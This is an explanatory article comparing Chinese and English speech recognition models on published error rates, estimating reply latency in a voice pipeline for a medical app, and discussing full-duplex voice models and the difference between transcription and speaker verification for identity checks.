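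Ming-Flash-Omni leads only on the name error rate. Qwen3-Omni makes fewer errors overall and misses fewer names, but its name error rate is much higher. This may be because it writes extra names, which raise that rate without counting as misses. If so, Ant's model may be better at ignoring wrong hints, which a medical app needs to do, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

Ming-Flash-Omni is presumably much larger than asr-tiny, which may not do as well.

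### Mandarin, English and dialects

Ant says that asr-tiny's mix of Mandarin, English, dialect and specialist data, together with hotwords and dialogue, improves recognition across the board in its products. The reports give no error rates and don't specify what Ant compared the model with.

Ant did publish such a comparison for Ming-Flash-Omni. Its average error rate was 3.39% on eight public Chinese tests, against 3.19% for Qwen3-Omni, and 3.64% on six English ones, against 3.69%. Those differences are small, but Ming-Flash-Omni had a much clearer advantage on dialects, averaging 8.8% across 15 regional test sets, all Ant's own, against 16.4% for Qwen3-Omni. It made about a third as many errors as Qwen3-Omni in Shanghai speech (10.2% against 31.0%), but more errors than Qwen3-Omni in the speech of north-eastern China and Shaanxi, both relatively close to standard Mandarin.

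Asr-tiny did worse than Qwen3-Omni on Ant's health recordings, with an error rate of 3.15% against 2.22%. The test used only 450 recordings, but health is one of the areas where Ant now uses asr-tiny.

Several open recognisers from 2026 were tested on some of the same public tests as Ming-Flash-Omni. WenetSpeech and SpeechIO are in Mandarin, and LibriSpeech has English audiobooks, split into clean and harder recordings. The figures are error rates in percent.

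| Model | Tested by | WenetSpeech, meetings | WenetSpeech, internet | SpeechIO | LibriSpeech, clean | LibriSpeech, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ming-Flash-Omni | Ant | 5.83 | 5.02 | 2.49 | 1.17 | 2.20 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Alibaba | 5.88 | 4.97 | 2.88 | 1.63 | 3.38 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | NIO | 4.00 | 4.13 | 2.55 | 1.56 | 3.49 |
| FireRedASR2S-LLM | NIO | 3.36 | 3.52 | 2.20 | 1.29 | 2.97 |
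| NIM4-ASR | NIO | 4.91 | 4.72 | 2.61 | 1.19 | 2.53 |
| Ming-3.0-asr-tiny | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |

The two rows for Qwen3-ASR show the risk of comparing results across papers. The same model had an error rate of 5.88% on meetings in Alibaba's test and 4.00% in NIO's. Xie and colleagues standardised details such as how numbers are written and the use of filler words before scoring, which probably explains much of the gap. FireRedASR2S-LLM leads in the Mandarin columns, but its results can therefore be compared safely only with the other NIO results.

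Model size alone doesn't seem to determine recognition accuracy. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B nearly matches Ming-Flash-Omni on both WenetSpeech tests with about a fiftieth as many parameters.

None of these tests measures medical vocabulary. In a separate internal test by Alibaba, its Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR-Flash recognised just over 95% of medical terms, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】阿里發布Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR-Flash，更聽得懂專業詞匯* (2026). At that rate, a recogniser still gets about one term in twenty wrong, so a health app should show the user the drug name before acting on it.

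### From a spoken question to a spoken reply

Suppose the patient asks about Lasix in a frightened voice, and the app answers through a chain of asr-tiny, a text model and a Ming-3.0 synthesiser. Each step can add a delay.

I found no measurements of this chain, so the estimate below combines figures for related models on different hardware. It excludes network delays and assumes a first sentence of 20 tokens.

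| Step | Added delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that the patient has finished | 0.5 s | Assumption |
| Start the transcript | 0.09 s | Qwen3-ASR-0.6B, one request at a time |
| Start the answer | 0.60 s | Ant's Ling-3.1-flash, with long inputs |
| Finish its first sentence | 0.07 s | Ling-3.1-flash, 3.28 ms per token |
| Produce the first sound | 0.9 s | Ming-omni-tts, faster streaming setting |
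| Total | About 2.2 s | |

The Ling-3.1-flash figures come from IT之家 and are for inputs averaging about 25,000 tokens, so a short question might get a faster answer. But with Ming-omni-tts's slower default streaming setting, the total rises to about 4.8 seconds.

Heavy traffic can also delay transcription. Shi and colleagues found that Qwen3-ASR-0.6B took an average of 92 milliseconds to produce its first token, but 3.2 seconds when it had 128 requests at once. Their test recordings lasted about two minutes, so short questions should load the system less.

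Streaming can shorten the wait after the user stops talking, because part of the recognition is already done. NIM4-ASR processes speech in 640-millisecond pieces while the user is still talking and revises the last few tokens as more sound arrives, so only a final pass remains when the user stops. Streaming reduces accuracy, because the recogniser has to settle on words before it has the whole sentence. Qwen3-ASR-0.6B's average error rate across four test sets rose from 3.48% to 4.40% with streaming.

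The patient's fear is lost at the first step, because the text model receives only the words. The text model could still write a direction such as "calm and reassuring" for the synthesiser, but it would have to guess the patient's mood. A recogniser with emotion labels would help, though the reports don't mention any for asr-tiny. Replacing asr-tiny with audio-flash might let the model that answers hear the patient's tone, but the tone wouldn't necessarily reach the synthesiser.

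### Speaking and taking in sound at once

A simple chain also handles interruptions badly. If the patient adds "I mean the 40-milligram tablets" during the reply, the app has to stop the audio, transcribe the new sentence and begin again.

Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live, released on 30 November 2026, works in both directions at once. IT之家 explains that it divides the conversation into short slices and places both sides on one timeline:

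A₁ → S₁ → A₂ → S₂ → ...

Each A is a slice of the user's audio, and each S records whether the model next speaks, continues or stays silent. The model produces every new S from the latest sound and the whole history, so it can change its reply halfway through a sentence and doesn't need a separate program to decide when the user has finished. The model that speaks receives audio instead of a transcript, so the frightened tone at least reaches it.

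The scores in 凤凰网's *千问发布全双工语音模型Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live* (2026) suggest that the model handles turn-taking well. It took its turn 99.2% of the time when the user finished speaking, and kept talking 96.9% of the time when the user only made a sound of agreement, such as "uh-huh". It was less reliable at completing tasks, succeeding on the first attempt 58.0% of the time on the FDB-V3 benchmark.

Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live still keeps part of the chain, because it can pass difficult questions to a background model while it continues the conversation. For the question about Lasix, the background model might check the patient's other medicines. Neither report specifies whether the background model receives the sound or only text, and neither gives a response time to compare with the 2.2 seconds above.

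Ant's chain of models may still suit a pharmacy better, because staff can correct "lay six" in the transcript and replace one model without changing the others. Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live is still in preview, and the reports mention API access but no downloadable weights.

### Recognising words and verifying a speaker

Ant says asr-tiny is already used for 安全核身, or secure identity checks, but this doesn't mean it can tell who is speaking. A recogniser should write the same digits whoever reads them, so its training encourages it to ignore differences between voices.

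Speaker verification depends on those differences. The system stores a voiceprint when the customer enrols, makes another from the new recording and compares them:

accept if similarity(new voiceprint, stored voiceprint) ≥ threshold

A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more real customers, such as those with a cold. The result is a yes or no on whether the speaker is who they claim to be, and the words they say may not matter.

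To verify a customer's identity, an app might display six random digits and ask the customer to read them aloud. The recogniser would confirm the digits, which blocks a recording made earlier, and a separate model would check that the voice is the customer's. A recogniser could also transcribe a spoken name or the answer to a security question.

These are guesses about asr-tiny's role. IT之家 and 凤凰网 list identity checks among its uses, but neither mentions a voiceprint, a second model or a test against impostors. If Ant relied on the words alone, anyone who could see the digits would pass. A voice comparison would make that harder, although a fraudster with a good clone of the customer's voice could have it read the digits too.
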